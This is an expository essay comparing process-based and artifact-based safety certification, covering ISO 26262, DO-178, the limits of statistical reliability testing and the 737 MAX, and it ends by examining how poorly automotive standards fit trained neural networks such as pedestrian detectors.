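# Process-based and artifact-based safety standards for neural networks

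## Certifying how a system was built and examining the system itself

A safety standard is a published document that lists the requirements a product, or the organisation behind it, must meet before a buyer or regulator should accept the product as safe enough for its use. Committees of manufacturers, engineers and officials write most standards. Following a standard is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it compulsory, as American law did in 2010 with the standard for baby walkers. A certificate is a written statement that an assessor has checked a product or organisation against the standard and found that it meets the requirements.

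*Conformity assessment*, a guide from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), defines certification as written assurance from an independent body that a product, process, service or system meets specific requirements. ISO publishes standards but leaves certification to external bodies. Accreditation bodies check these certifiers, although ISO notes that accreditation is not compulsory. Some certificates instead come from the manufacturer or importer. A laboratory accepted by the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) must run the tests for baby walkers sold in the United States, but under the rules in CPSC's *Infant Walkers*, the manufacturer or importer then issues the certificate.

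Assessors use two broad kinds of evidence. Process evidence concerns how people made the product, such as plans, minutes of reviews, records of data handling, and proof that the staff were competent. Artifact evidence concerns the finished product, such as test results, mathematical proofs, and findings from taking it apart. When it is unclear which kind a piece of evidence is, assessors can ask whether a stranger could have produced it from the finished product alone. A stranger could measure the force that tips over a baby walker, for example, but could not reconstruct the minutes of its design review.

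### The baby walker and the pacemaker

In *On Software Certification* (2010), Wassyng, Maibaum and Lawford imagined a regulator who approved baby walkers the way regulators approve software. The manufacturer would submit its requirements, its design, reviews of both, a test plan and test results, and the regulator would base its decision on these documents. Real regulators are very unlikely to look at the development process. They independently run tests written specifically for walkers, such as those in the American standard ASTM F977. One test stops the walker against an obstacle and measures the force that tips it over. Another simulates a child leaning over the edge and measures the turning force that tips it over.

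Such tests measure only what their designers thought of. Wassyng and colleagues note that the two tipping tests could not have predicted whether a baby would fall down an unguarded staircase. A stair-fall test entered the standard in 1997. CPSC (2010) reported that injuries fell by 88% between 1994 and 2008 and thought the new test might explain the drop, though fewer families buying walkers would also reduce injuries. According to Health Canada's *Injury Data Analysis Leads to Baby Walker Ban*, the Canadian government banned the sale of walkers in April 2004 after its scientists had studied the injury data. In June 2026, walkers were still on the list of prohibited products in the Government of Canada's *Canada Consumer Product Safety Act* (2014). Wassyng and colleagues say the product standard contributed to the ban. Because the walkers met their stated requirements, Health Canada could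 conclude that the problem was the idea of a walker and not shoddy manufacture.

Wassyng and colleagues found that guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) described the kind of development process that tends to produce good software, but did not specify what properties the finished software should have or approved ways to measure them. They found it strange that pacemakers were held to generic standards for writing software when walkers had to undergo tests designed specifically for walkers.

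The contrast is more accurate for the software than for the device around it. Under the pacemaker standard from ISO (2019), testers examine samples of the actual device. The FDA's reviewers also receive more than process records. *Content of Premarket Submissions for Device Software Functions, Final Guidance* (Fulmer, Paulsen and Deoras, 2023) sets out what the agency recommends for software whose failure would carry a probable risk of death or serious injury. The manufacturer submits the requirements, the detailed design, a risk file, a list of known bugs left unfixed, and test reports at every level from single units to the whole system, with expected and observed results. To cover its development practices, it may simply declare that it followed IEC 62304, the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for the life cycle of medical software. That standard does not cover validation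 and final release of the device, according to its summary (IEC, 2006). Much of the file is therefore evidence about the artifact, but the manufacturer supplies the tests, and the guidance contains no published test, comparable to the tipping test, that every pacemaker program must pass.

Such a trial would be hard to write for software, so judging the development process was easier. A walker that stays upright under a given push will also stay upright under a slightly weaker one, so a few measurements cover a whole range of pushes. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) attributes the persuasive power of a few tests to this continuity in physical things. Programs lack it, so one changed digit in the input can send a program down a branch that no test has covered. Wassyng and colleagues add that software engineers have no real consensus on which measurements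 of a program are essential.

Certifying a product by its process provides only indirect evidence about the product. Wassyng and colleagues compare it to a murder trial that rests on circumstantial evidence alone, because a good process makes good products more likely overall but guarantees nothing about a particular one. The National Research Council's committee likewise held that an organisation with the very best process can still produce seriously flawed software. In *Software safety*, Habli, Hawkins and Kelly (2010) explained that a rigorous process gives an assessor grounds to trust its outputs, such as test reports, but that a further argument is needed to show from those reports that the program performs its safety function reliably enough. The prescriptive standards they discussed lacked that argument.

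Artifact evidence also depends on process evidence. A test result applies to the software in use only if somebody tested that same version, and the National Research Council's committee observed that a developer has to appeal to the process to show this. Of 3,140 medical device recalls between 1992 and 1998, the FDA attributed 242 to software failures. In 192 of those, a change made after the software's initial production and distribution introduced the defect, so even a perfect test of the original release would have missed it. According to the National Academies' *Summary of Closing Session*, experts at a 2004 workshop on software certification reached some consensus that assessors need both kinds of evidence, with process evidence secondary.

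### Methods and goals, organisations and products

Arguments about process and artifact often involve two other distinctions. One is between standards that prescribe methods and standards that state goals. *Objective vs. Prescriptive Standards for Certification of Software-Intensive Systems* (Joyce, 2011) compares a rule of each kind. IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, lists programming restrictions: no dynamic variables, limited use of pointers, and limited use of recursion. DO-178B, then the standard for aircraft software, includes the objective that "software partitioning is confirmed", meaning that one part of the program cannot disturb another. Both rules concern the finished program, but the IEC rule prescribes the method, while the DO-178B rule states a result and leaves the method to the developer.

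Joyce compared standards that set goals with standards that prescribe methods. A goal leaves room for new techniques, such as a formal proof that the partitions hold, but it relies on professional judgment, which is open to ignorance, abuse and wishful thinking. A list of methods is easier to plan for and to check, but it rules out sound designs that use recursion and encourages box-ticking. Joyce thought that for software, prescription goes with process and goals go with evidence about the product, because nobody could write a list of measures long enough to assure a complex program. That may well be true of software, but prescriptive standards can also concern the product. Building codes for retaining walls, for example, prescribe in detail what the wall must be like. *The Recent Trend to Assurance Cases Pros and Cons*, a set of slides on the same debate, describes the standards of classical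 engineering as both highly prescriptive and highly product-focused, and the walker's tipping test fits that description.

The other distinction is between certifying an organisation and certifying a product. To meet ISO 9001, the best-known standard for quality management, a company must find out what customers and the law require, manage its processes, audit itself and correct its errors. *Expected Outcomes for Accredited Certification to ISO 9001*, published by the International Accreditation Forum and ISO, warns that such certification does not imply that the product itself meets any standard. An ISO 9001 certificate covers whatever the company makes within its scope, including products that nobody has yet designed. Other process evidence can be far more specific, such as the minutes of a review of one pacemaker's requirements.

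Evidence about the process is informative when a factory makes thousands of identical parts. As the National Research Council's committee explained, a sample of the parts gives a measure of the process, which in turn determines the quality of the unsampled parts. Software developers rarely make the same thing twice, so this inference doesn't hold for software.

A single standard can require both process and artifact evidence. DO-178C, which replaced DO-178B in 2011, requires developers to review the software's requirements for accuracy and consistency and to keep records of these reviews, which are process evidence. For more critical software, it also requires them to measure how much of the code their tests exercise, which provides evidence from the code itself. DO-178C is a process standard on balance, but one has to go through the standard's requirements individually to know what a certificate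 under it supports.

### A trained network as an engineered object

Everything so far concerns software that people write. The programmer of a pacemaker writes a rule such as "if no heartbeat arrives within the set interval, send a pulse", and a reviewer can find that line and compare it with the requirement. A neural network has no such line. It is a very long formula made of simple units. Each unit takes in some numbers x₁ to xₙ, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products together with a constant b, and applies a simple function to the sum. A common choice replaces negative sums with zero:

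output = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Units are arranged in layers, and the outputs of one layer become the inputs of the next. Developers choose the number of units and how they connect, but not the weights, which usually start out as random numbers.

Training supplies the values. The developers collect examples with the right answers attached, run an example through the network and compute a single number, the loss L, that measures how far the output is from the answer. Calculus then gives, for every weight, the effect that a small change in it would have on the loss, and the training program moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers it:

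new w = old w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here η is a small constant that sets the step size. After many repetitions the weights fit the examples, and the developers save them to a file. The trained model is that file together with the formula it completes.

People still write the code that trains a neural network and the code that runs the finished model, and a reviewer can read both. But the same code could run a network that recognises cats if someone loaded different weights, so reading it line by line leaves most of the behaviour unexamined. The reviewer also won't find the reason for a particular weight's value in any design document.

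In a car's pedestrian detection system, for example, a camera behind the windscreen records many images a second. For each image, the network outputs boxes marking where a person may be, each with a score between 0 and 1. Conventional software discards the boxes with low scores, estimates how far away each remaining person is and how fast the gap is closing, and applies the brakes if a collision is about to happen. The detector can miss a person or report one where there is none, which can make the car brake hard with a lorry close behind. Lowering the score at which the software accepts a box reduces missed pedestrians but adds false alarms. The artifact an assessor has to judge is the trained network together with the camera, the surrounding software and the brakes.

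### Two things that "opaque" can mean

People often call a system like this opaque, and the word runs together two separate lacks.

The detector has no complete specification, which would state the right output for every possible input. Its input is a grid of numbers for the brightness and colour of each point in the image. A short rule can cover infinitely many inputs, as "return the same numbers in ascending order" does for sorting lists, but nobody can write one that picks out the grids that show a pedestrian. People recognise pedestrians without being able to state the rule, and they disagree about borderline cases, such as a man pushing a bicycle, a child with only an arm visible behind a parked van, or a life-size photograph on the side of a bus. Labelled examples take the place of the missing rule, but they cover only a finite sample of scenes. Developers can still write partial specifications,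 which state a property that all outputs must have, for example that slightly darkening an image must never make the detector miss a person it had detected.

The detector also lacks internals that a reader can follow. Nothing here need be secret: anyone with the file can read each of its millions of weights. What the reader cannot do is tell from them how the network arrives at its boxes. Strictly speaking, only this second lack makes a model opaque. (A supplier who refuses to hand over the weights creates a different problem, one of access, which a contract or a law could solve.)

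A system can lack a complete specification and still have readable internals, or the reverse. A network trained to sort ten numbers has a complete specification, but its weights may be just as hard to read as those of a network without one. A programmer could write a pedestrian detector by hand, with rules about upright shapes and their proportions, and a reviewer could follow every line but would still have no full statement of the right answers to check it against. Without a complete specification, a tester has no rule that settles the right answer for each new image, and a mathematician can prove only partial properties. When the internals are unreadable, a reviewer cannot trace a requirement to the part of the network that fulfils it. Better tools for reading networks would help with this tracing but would not supply a missing specification.

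An assessor approving the pedestrian detector can study how its developers gathered the images, trained the network and reviewed the results. The assessor can also examine the finished detector, either from the outside or by inspecting its weights. Which safety claims can each kind of evidence support when nobody can fully specify the detector's task or follow how it works?

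## How functional safety standards certify a development process, and why

ISO 26262, the car industry's voluntary standard for functional safety, mostly requires process evidence from a carmaker developing a pedestrian detector. Functional safety is the engineering discipline of preventing harm from malfunctions in electrical, electronic and software systems. ISO published the standard in 2011 as a version of IEC 61508 for road vehicles and revised it in 2018. *Assessment of Safety Standards for Automotive Electronic Control Systems* (Van Eikema Hommes, 2016), written for the US road safety regulator, compared it with five other standards. ISO 26262 sets out a sequence of steps in which designers have to consider safety, whereas US federal vehicle standards specify a test and a minimum performance for the finished car.

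### From a hazard to a grade

Developers first define the item, which is the system under development with its functions and boundaries, and then list its hazards. In ISO 26262, a hazard is a potential source of harm caused by the item malfunctioning, so the definition excludes harm caused by a system that works as its designers intended.

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has published a worked example for automated lane centering, which steers a car to keep it in its lane. The analysts found five hazards for the vehicle as a whole. The system could steer too little, steer too much, switch off unexpectedly, mishandle the handover to the driver, or interfere with other systems in the car.

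Next, they rated each hazard in each driving situation on three scales. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries). Exposure runs from E0 to E4, based on how often the car is in that situation. Controllability runs from C0, where people can generally avoid the harm, to C3, where they mostly can't. A lookup table turns the three ratings into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), a grade from A to D that sets how much rigour the development needs. When all three ratings are 1 or above, a total of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Lower totals are labelled QM, for quality management, which means ordinary quality control is enough.

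If the lane centering steers too little at 100 to 130 km/h on a divided highway, the car could leave the road and hit something rigid. The crash could kill someone (S3), and cars spend more than a tenth of their operating time in such driving (E4). If the driver has stopped paying attention, nobody corrects the steering in time (C3). These ratings add up to 10, so the hazard gets ASIL D. With an attentive driver, the analysts rated the same hazard ASIL B. They assessed 48 driving situations and gave each hazard the highest ASIL it received in any of them.

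The grade therefore depends heavily on an estimate of how people will behave. NHTSA's analysts found no clear guidance in the standard on controllability for automated cars, so they assumed C3 for the highest levels of automation. Van Eikema Hommes examined a case in which a driver takes a tight exit ramp with adaptive cruise control on, and the system, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, doesn't slow the car enough. A rear-end crash in this case rates S3. But exit ramps are a small part of driving (E2), and the standard's examples treat the loss of a driver aid as easy to control, so this potentially fatal scenario is graded QM. Another situation could still raise the hazard's final grade. To measure controllability properly, a company would need extensive trials with real drivers and the actual controls, but the details of those controls rarely exist when the developers assign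 the grade.

Developers then set a safety goal for each hazard, a top-level requirement with the same ASIL as the hazard. One of the five goals for lane centering is to prevent the system from steering so little that the car leaves its lane. The developers break the goals down into requirements for individual components and choose an architecture that can meet them. For example, two controllers could check each other and put the system into a safe state as soon as they disagree. Three controllers could vote, so that the system keeps working after one of them fails, which matters when no driver is ready to take over. NHTSA's analysts derived 47 functional safety requirements this way. They used the 2011 edition, but the contents list of the 2018 edition of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* has the same steps in the same order.

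### What the grade demands of the software team

Software requirements inherit the ASIL in turn. The team follows the V-model, in which each design step has a matching check against its specification. On the left side of the V, the team writes the software safety requirements, designs the architecture, and then designs and codes the individual units. On the right side, it tests the units, tests them joined together, and then checks the whole program against the safety requirements. The V-model assumes a complete specification at each step, which a network trained to recognise pedestrians lacks.

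The standard then lists techniques for each stage and marks how strongly it recommends each one at each ASIL. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, counted 75 such techniques in the software part of the 2011 edition. They reproduce the table for handling errors, which is typical of the rest and uses "++" for highly recommended, "+" for recommended, and "o" for no recommendation for or against.

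| Method for handling errors | ASIL A | ASIL B | ASIL C | ASIL D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static recovery mechanism | + | + | + | + |
| Graceful degradation | + | + | ++ | ++ |
| Independent parallel redundancy | o | o | + | ++ |
| Correcting codes for data | + | + | + | + |

Graceful degradation means that after a fault the system gives up some functions and keeps the vital ones running. Independent parallel redundancy means that separate implementations do the same job side by side. A team working at ASIL B can omit parallel redundancy without comment, while a team working at ASIL D needs a good reason to omit it. The other two methods have the same mark at every grade. The table contains no failure rates. ISO 26262 includes numerical measures for random hardware failures, such as a chip wearing out, but software doesn't wear out, and the standard offers only methods for it.

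Finally, people outside the project check the work. Part 2 of ISO 26262 provides for reviews of the key documents, an audit of the process, and an assessment of whether the item has achieved functional safety. At ASIL D the assessor must be independent of the developing department in management, resources and authority to release the product, but may still work for the same company.

### The same approach in aircraft

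Aviation has used this kind of standard for longer. The first version of DO-178 dates from 1982. DO-178B, which followed in 1992, sorts software into levels by the worst effect a failure could have on the aircraft. Rushby explained in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (2011) that Level A is for software whose failure could prevent the aircraft from flying on and landing safely, and that its developers must meet 66 objectives. Level B has 65, Level C 57 and Level D 28. Typical objectives are that plans exist and that every requirement can be traced to its code and tests. People independent of the development team must do some of the checks.

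The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States, can't supervise all this with its own staff, so it approves engineers who work for the manufacturers to do much of the oversight. They review each project at several points during development. These engineers know their systems better than outsiders would, and the arrangement lets far more people take part in the oversight, though Rushby concedes that it looks like a conflict of interest.

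Aviation regulators state how often failures may happen. For a catastrophic failure, the usual figure is 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, or one in a billion hours. Rushby explains this figure with a calculation. A hundred aircraft of one type, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, accumulate about 10 million hours. If each aircraft has ten systems, each with ten potentially catastrophic failures, there are 100 ways to lose an aircraft, and none should happen in those 10 million hours. Each failure can therefore have a rate of at most about one in a billion hours. The figure is 10⁻⁷ for the next category down, failures that leave the crew struggling to cope.

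These rates don't obviously correspond to the objectives. The tolerable rate for Level A is a hundredth of that for Level B, but Level A adds only one objective and requires more independent checking. Habli and colleagues quote a warning in DO-178B that developing software to a given level does not imply a failure rate for it.

DO-178C kept this scheme. Rushby describes it as essentially a series of supplements to DO-178B on newer techniques such as formal methods (mathematical proofs about programs) and object-oriented programming. According to Van Eikema Hommes, developers under DO-178C still accept the safety requirements set by the engineers of the larger system, grade software by severity alone, and still can't use statistical models of software reliability to gain approval.

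### Why nobody measures the failure rate instead

If the aim is less than one failure in a billion hours, the obvious check is to run the software and count failures. The arithmetic rules this out. Suppose a program fails at a constant rate of λ failures per hour. The chance that it runs for t hours without failing is

P(no failure in t hours) = e^(−λt)

A tester who wants to show that the rate is below λ runs the program for t hours and sees no failure. A program with a rate of λ or worse could also get through by luck, but the chance of that is at most e^(−λt). For 95% confidence, the tester has to bring this chance down to 5%:

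e^(−λt) = 0.05, so t = ln(20)/λ ≈ 3/λ

For a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, this means 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Running 100 copies in parallel reduces the time to 3,400 years. A million cars, each driven for an hour a day, would reach 3 billion hours in about eight years, but the manufacturer would have to sell them first and leave the software unchanged throughout.

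Ladkin (2015), in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, gives the same multiple (and 4.6/λ for 99% confidence) and lists the conditions under which it holds. For example, the test inputs must follow the same distribution as in later use, and the testers must notice every failure. In one assessment, the developers were certain that their software did not depend on GPS signals and had taken care to avoid such a dependence. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the software soon stopped working as intended. Testing with good GPS reception would not have revealed this problem, however many hours the software ran without failure.

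In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli made the classic case that the problem cannot be avoided. They considered a system allowed a 10⁻⁹ probability of failure on a ten-hour flight, which means it fails on average once every 10 billion hours. Testers could expect to wait over a million years to see one failure if they ran a single copy, and 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies in parallel.

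They then examined two shortcuts. The first is to measure a program's failure rate as programmers remove bugs, then fit a curve to the measurements and extrapolate. In data from an earlier experiment, one program's chance of failing on a given input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. At ten inputs a second, the flight system needs a failure chance of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. The fitted curve reaches that level after 23 bugs are removed, but the 23rd bug would cause failures so rarely that finding it would take 340,000 years of testing. Across the six programs in the experiment, the required testing time ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

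The second shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and use the majority output. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, the chance that at least two fail together is about 3 × (10⁻⁶)², or three in a trillion. But when Knight and Leveson had 27 versions of one program written and ran each on a million inputs, far more failures coincided than would be expected if they were independent. A tester could try to measure the rate of coinciding failures directly, but that rate has to be as low as the target for the whole system, so measuring it would take as long as testing the whole system. Butler and Finelli give an example in which the versions would fail together once in 10 billion hours if they were independent, but actually do so once in 10 million. A hundred years of testing would most likely show no joint failures, and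 the testers would wrongly conclude that the versions were independent.

The argument applies to systems that run continuously and must have extremely low failure rates. An emergency shutdown system in a nuclear plant acts only on demand, perhaps once in several years, and its target may be one failure in a thousand demands. By Ladkin's figures, 3,000 simulated demands without a failure are enough to show that it meets this target. For continuously running software, Habli and colleagues put the lowest failure rate that testing can show before release at roughly 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁴ failures per hour. The Level A target is at least 100,000 times lower.

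Butler and Finelli saw only two options, to relax the targets or to stop trying to show by experiment that they are met, and they liked neither. Standards such as DO-178B and IEC 61508 in effect take the second option. They keep the numerical target for the system but accept evidence of careful development instead of a measured failure rate for the software.

### How more rigour could mean fewer failures

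It isn't obvious that this substitution is legitimate. Rushby offers a justification that builds on work by Bertolino, Strigini and Littlewood. Call a program perfect if it will never cause a safety failure, however long it runs. Perfect is stronger than correct, because a correct program only has to meet its written requirements, and those may be wrong. Nobody can be certain that a program is perfect, but an assessor can hold some degree of belief that it is, and more careful development should raise that belief. Since a perfect program never fails, the chance of failure on a given demand comes entirely from the case where the program is imperfect:

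P(fails) ≤ P(imperfect) × P(fails given imperfect)

Work on the development process lowers the first factor, and tests of the finished program put a limit on the second.

Rushby uses the formula to compare two industries. Nuclear regulators assume that the software is imperfect, so they set the first factor to 1 and require enough random testing to show that the second is below 10⁻³. If they accepted that good development lowers the first factor to 0.1, they would only need to show 10⁻² for the second, and could reach the same overall figure with a tenth of the testing. Aircraft regulators instead assume that imperfect software will fail, so they set the second factor to 1 and rely entirely on the first. To reach 10⁻⁹ this way, an assessor would have to believe that at most about one Level A program in a billion has a dangerous flaw.

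Rushby doesn't believe that. Software has played a part in several serious incidents, and the programs involved had run for far less than a billion hours, so the real failure rate of recent aircraft software may be around 10⁻⁷ per hour or worse. Manufacturers also test whole aircraft extensively, although they claim no credit for this under DO-178B. If that testing holds the second factor to 10⁻³, the first is about 10⁻⁷ ÷ 10⁻³, or 10⁻⁴. On this rough estimate, a program developed to Level A has one chance in 10,000 of containing a dangerous flaw, and testing the finished aircraft lowers the failure rate by another factor of a thousand.

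Rushby admits that the estimate leaves out some technicalities, such as the difference between failures per demand and failures per hour. It is also inferred from the incident record, so it isn't independent evidence that the standard works. But it does show that a good record under a process standard may be due in large part to tests of the artifact.

### Whether the standards work

The main evidence in favour of certifying the process is aviation's safety record. Rushby wrote in 2011 that nobody had attributed any crash in passenger service to a software error. He also wrote that half of all aviation deaths used to come from disoriented pilots flying sound aircraft into the ground, and that warning systems that only software makes possible had largely ended such accidents.

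But other factors could explain the record. Investigators study every accident and incident, and the lessons go into later designs. Airliners are similar to one another and change slowly. A few experienced companies build most of the systems, and Boeing and Airbus have traditionally supervised their suppliers closely. Rushby lists these factors and concludes that nobody knows exactly how well DO-178B works, or why. Some of these conditions were already weakening in 2011, as manufacturers outsourced software to firms with no tradition of safety work and supervised them less. For that reason Rushby, who has a favorable view of the standard, suggested that certification should perhaps look more at the software itself and less at how people developed it.

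Almost no studies have directly tested whether these standards work. In *A Strategy for Improving Safety Related Software Engineering Standards*, Fenton and Neil (1998) report coming across more than 250 software engineering standards. They searched the literature, ran a few studies of company standards, and found no evidence that any existing standard improved software at a reasonable cost. They were more worried that most standards were worded in a way that made their effectiveness impossible to test. ISO 26262, which came later, has a similar problem. Its goal is the absence of "unreasonable risk", and NHTSA's analysts explain that developers address unreasonable risk by following the standard's recommendations. If success means following the recommendations, no accident statistics could show that the recommendations fail.

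Graydon and Holloway reached a similar conclusion in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, after a 2014 workshop on the question. They wrote that little is known about whether such standards work, and that people disagree about what "work" would mean. A standard could reduce uncertainty about a program's behaviour, prevent particular mistakes that caused past accidents, keep incompetent firms out of the market, or give inspectors the leverage to insist on a safer design. They also noted that a third factor, such as developers' care, could produce both the compliance and the safety seen in aviation. Several workshop participants thought that the best teams would go on building safe software without the standards. Accidents are too rare to use for comparing standards, and a proper study would need defect records, which companies are reluctant to release.

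Grading by levels is central to both ISO 26262 and DO-178C, and it assumes that software developed to a higher level fails less often. Habli and colleagues cite a 2001 assessment by McDermid that the evidence did not support this assumption. McDermid did not regard the finding as conclusive, but it leaves the grading without much empirical support.

### Wrong requirements and the Boeing 737 MAX

According to Rushby, essentially all failures of flight software came from improper requirements, and none from programming errors. This claim is based on published incident reports and anecdotes, because companies keep their internal data private. If it is correct, DO-178B is effective at ensuring that code meets its requirements, and the weakness is in the earlier step, where engineers turn the aircraft's safety needs into software requirements.

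Rushby's statement about crashes stopped being true in October 2018, when a Boeing 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea. In March 2019 a second 737 MAX, flown by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed after leaving Addis Ababa. The two crashes killed 346 people. Both aircraft had a software function called MCAS, which pushes the nose down when the aircraft seems to be pitched up too far. On both flights, MCAS reacted to false readings from a single sensor and repeatedly pushed the nose down.

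Indonesia's transport safety committee published its final report on the first crash in 2019. It listed the dependence on one sensor and mistaken assumptions about the pilots' response among the contributing factors. The US National Transportation Safety Board examined the certification the same year and found that Boeing had rated an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", two categories below catastrophic. Boeing had tested such activations in a simulator, but had not simulated the sensor fault that could cause them or the confusing alarms that came with it.

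Rushby counts flawed requirements as a cause of software failure, so by his measure these were two software crashes. His statement holds only if the design is blamed instead of the software, on the grounds that MCAS did what its requirements specified. The crashes also fit the diagnosis that the danger lies in the requirements. A rating of "major" by itself calls for Level C, which has 57 objectives. The nine additional objectives of Level A would have meant more checks of the code against the same bad requirement. A catastrophic rating would have mattered because the regulations don't allow any single failure to cause a catastrophe, and a design that relied on one sensor would have broken that rule. The decisive error was misjudging how well people would cope. Carmakers make the same kind of judgment when they rate controllability under ISO 26262.

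The aircraft also had a programming fault. An alert that should have warned pilots when the two sensors disagreed did not work on most of the fleet, because the display software did not meet its requirements. DO-178B should catch this kind of mismatch, so Rushby's "none" was too generous as a general rule, even if it was accurate for the incidents known in 2011.

### The inductive gap and the defenders' reply

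Habli and colleagues found that prescriptive standards lack an argument leading from "the team used the methods for this level" to "the software fails less often than once in so many hours". They call this an "inductive gap". An inductive argument makes its conclusion probable without guaranteeing it. They quote Redmill, who noted that the choice of methods for each level in IEC 61508 is a value judgment. When the engineers of the larger system ask for a failure rate, a software engineer can report instead that the team followed the process for its level.

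Rushby defends standards by arguing that the reasoning behind them exists, although nobody has written it down. Experts from industry and government argue for years over what a standard should require, and in doing so they construct a general safety argument for a whole class of products. The resulting standard draws on a great deal of experience and sets a minimum that a single company, arguing its own case from scratch, might not reach. After a British Nimrod military aircraft crashed in 2006, an independent review found that the safety argument written specifically for the Nimrod was worthless. Like the critics, however, Rushby wants standards to state how their requirements support their safety goals.

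Unwritten reasoning does little harm while new products resemble old ones, but it becomes a problem when developers want to use a different technique. DO-178B allows a replacement that satisfies the intent of the original objective, but that intent is usually not recorded. At Level A, for example, tests must exercise the code's branching conditions very thoroughly, and testers must derive them from the requirements. Rushby points out that this rule has two benefits besides its apparent purpose of thorough testing. It forces the team to write requirements as detailed as the code, since otherwise the tests would miss some branches, and it exposes code that no requirement calls for. A developer who replaced the rule with another form of thorough testing could lose both benefits without noticing.

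## What ISO 26262 asks for that a trained network cannot supply

The objection that ISO 26262 doesn't suit systems that interpret a road scene is nearly as old as the standard. In 2012, the year after the first edition, Spanfelner, Richter and four other engineers from the German inspection company TÜV SÜD and the car parts supplier Bosch traced the problem to designers' assumptions about the world in *Challenges in applying the ISO 26262 for driver assistance systems*. Designers rely on such assumptions at each step from one level of the V-model down to the next. For example, an airbag has to open in an accident, and its designers turn this goal into a requirement to open when the car's acceleration passes a threshold. They assume that only accidents produce such an acceleration. In 2009 Germany's Federal Court of Justice decided a case in which a pothole had set off an airbag. The software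 had met its specification, but the assumption behind the specification was wrong.

Engineers can at least analyse an assumption like this before they build anything, because it covers every possible sensor reading. They have no such rule for a camera system that has to recognise objects. Instead, they fit a general-purpose formula, such as a neural network, to labelled recordings of drives.

This leaves a gap on both sides of the V. On the left side, the safety goals never become software requirements that a programmer could implement, because the requirements only describe a formula that could be trained to do almost anything. On the right side, module tests check that the formula and the training program work as written. According to Spanfelner and colleagues, a team can test every untrained neuron, as the coverage rules require, but these tests show only that each neuron works as a neuron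 should. Software that gives the right answers on the recordings counts as correct, regardless of how it behaves on the road.

The engineers proposed treating these errors the way ISO 26262 treats random hardware failures. The manufacturer would state how often the whole system may violate a safety goal, run the finished system on a large set of real data, and estimate whether it stays below that rate. An independent assessor would judge the testing process. The certificate would depend much more on artifact evidence than it does under the standard. However, the lower the permitted failure rate, the more data is needed to show that the system meets it, and the engineers conceded that a rigorous proof is impossible.

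They asked for the second edition to cover the problem. That edition appeared in December 2018. According to ISO, its software part does not address the nominal performance of electronic systems, meaning how well they work when nothing is broken. A separate standard on the safety of the intended functionality, ISO 21448, covers that subject.

### An audit of the standard

In 2017, Salay and colleagues reviewed the first edition of ISO 26262 and found five areas where machine learning needs different treatment. One is the definition of a hazard, which requires a malfunction. They wanted a broader definition because a driver who trusts automated steering too much and stops watching the road is in danger even if the steering works perfectly. Another is fault analysis. Training can introduce faults that programming cannot, such as those caused by a badly chosen training set, and finding them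 takes special tools. But these faults produce a wrong output for some input, as most software faults do, and the standard's existing failure analysis can handle that.

The third area is the use of training examples in place of a specification, which Spanfelner and colleagues had already identified. Salay and colleagues added the example of the pedestrian and concluded that if a function can't be fully specified, the standard should replace the demand for a complete specification with other requirements. The fourth area is the use of a single network for the whole driving task.

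The last area is the software part's list of 75 techniques. Of these, 34 apply to individual units of code, where the audit assumed a network would sit. About 40% of the 34 have no meaning for a trained model. For example, a rule against using one name for two things cannot apply to a network because it has no variable names. Other techniques, such as testing at the boundaries of the permitted input values, carry over unchanged because they only involve inputs and outputs. Testers can also inject faults into a network by breaking connections or changing weights at random. A third group needs adapting, including the walk-through, in which a programmer leads colleagues through the code, because nobody can do this with a list of weights.

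The 40% does not directly measure lost safety. A network cannot contain a mix-up between two variables with the same name, so losing the rule against it does not by itself make the network less safe. Part of the mismatch also has little to do with machine learning, because the standard's rules were written for languages like C and fit other mature styles of programming badly too. However, the highly recommended techniques that carry over are mostly those for the lower ASILs, so the standard fits a network worst at the higher ASILs, where a failure would be most dangerous.

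### How many of the recommended methods survive

A year later, in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, Salay and Czarnecki (2018) calculated the separate effects of lacking a specification and lacking readable internals. They counted 83 methods in the same edition, apparently because they included eight coding guidelines that the earlier count left out. They separated verification (checking a design or program against its specification) from testing (running it).

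For each ASIL, the score is the weighted share of methods that a team can still use:

S(a) = Σ C(m) · R(m, a) / Σ R(m, a)

Here a is the ASIL, and both sums run over all the methods m of one type. R is 2 if the standard highly recommends the method at that ASIL, 1 if it recommends it, and 0 if it makes no recommendation. C is 1 if the method still works under the given condition and 0 if not.

Suppose there were only three verification methods. The standard highly recommends inspection (weight 2) and recommends walk-throughs and semantic analysis (weight 1 each). In semantic analysis, a tool translates the program into an equivalent form that it can analyse. If nobody can read the network's internals, people can't do inspections or walk-throughs, but the tool still works. The score is 1 / (2 + 1 + 1), or 0.25. This is lower than the one in three that a plain count would give, because inspection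 has the most weight.

Salay and Czarnecki did this for all the verification and testing methods and averaged the results over the four ASILs, which differed very little.

| Condition | Verification | Testing |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but readable internals | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Complete specification, but unreadable internals | 0.26 | 0.97 |

Unreadable internals hardly affect testing, because most tests only need inputs and outputs, but they rule out about three quarters of verification, much of which is done by people reading. A missing specification rules out about half of both testing and verification, since a tester has nothing to compare the output with.

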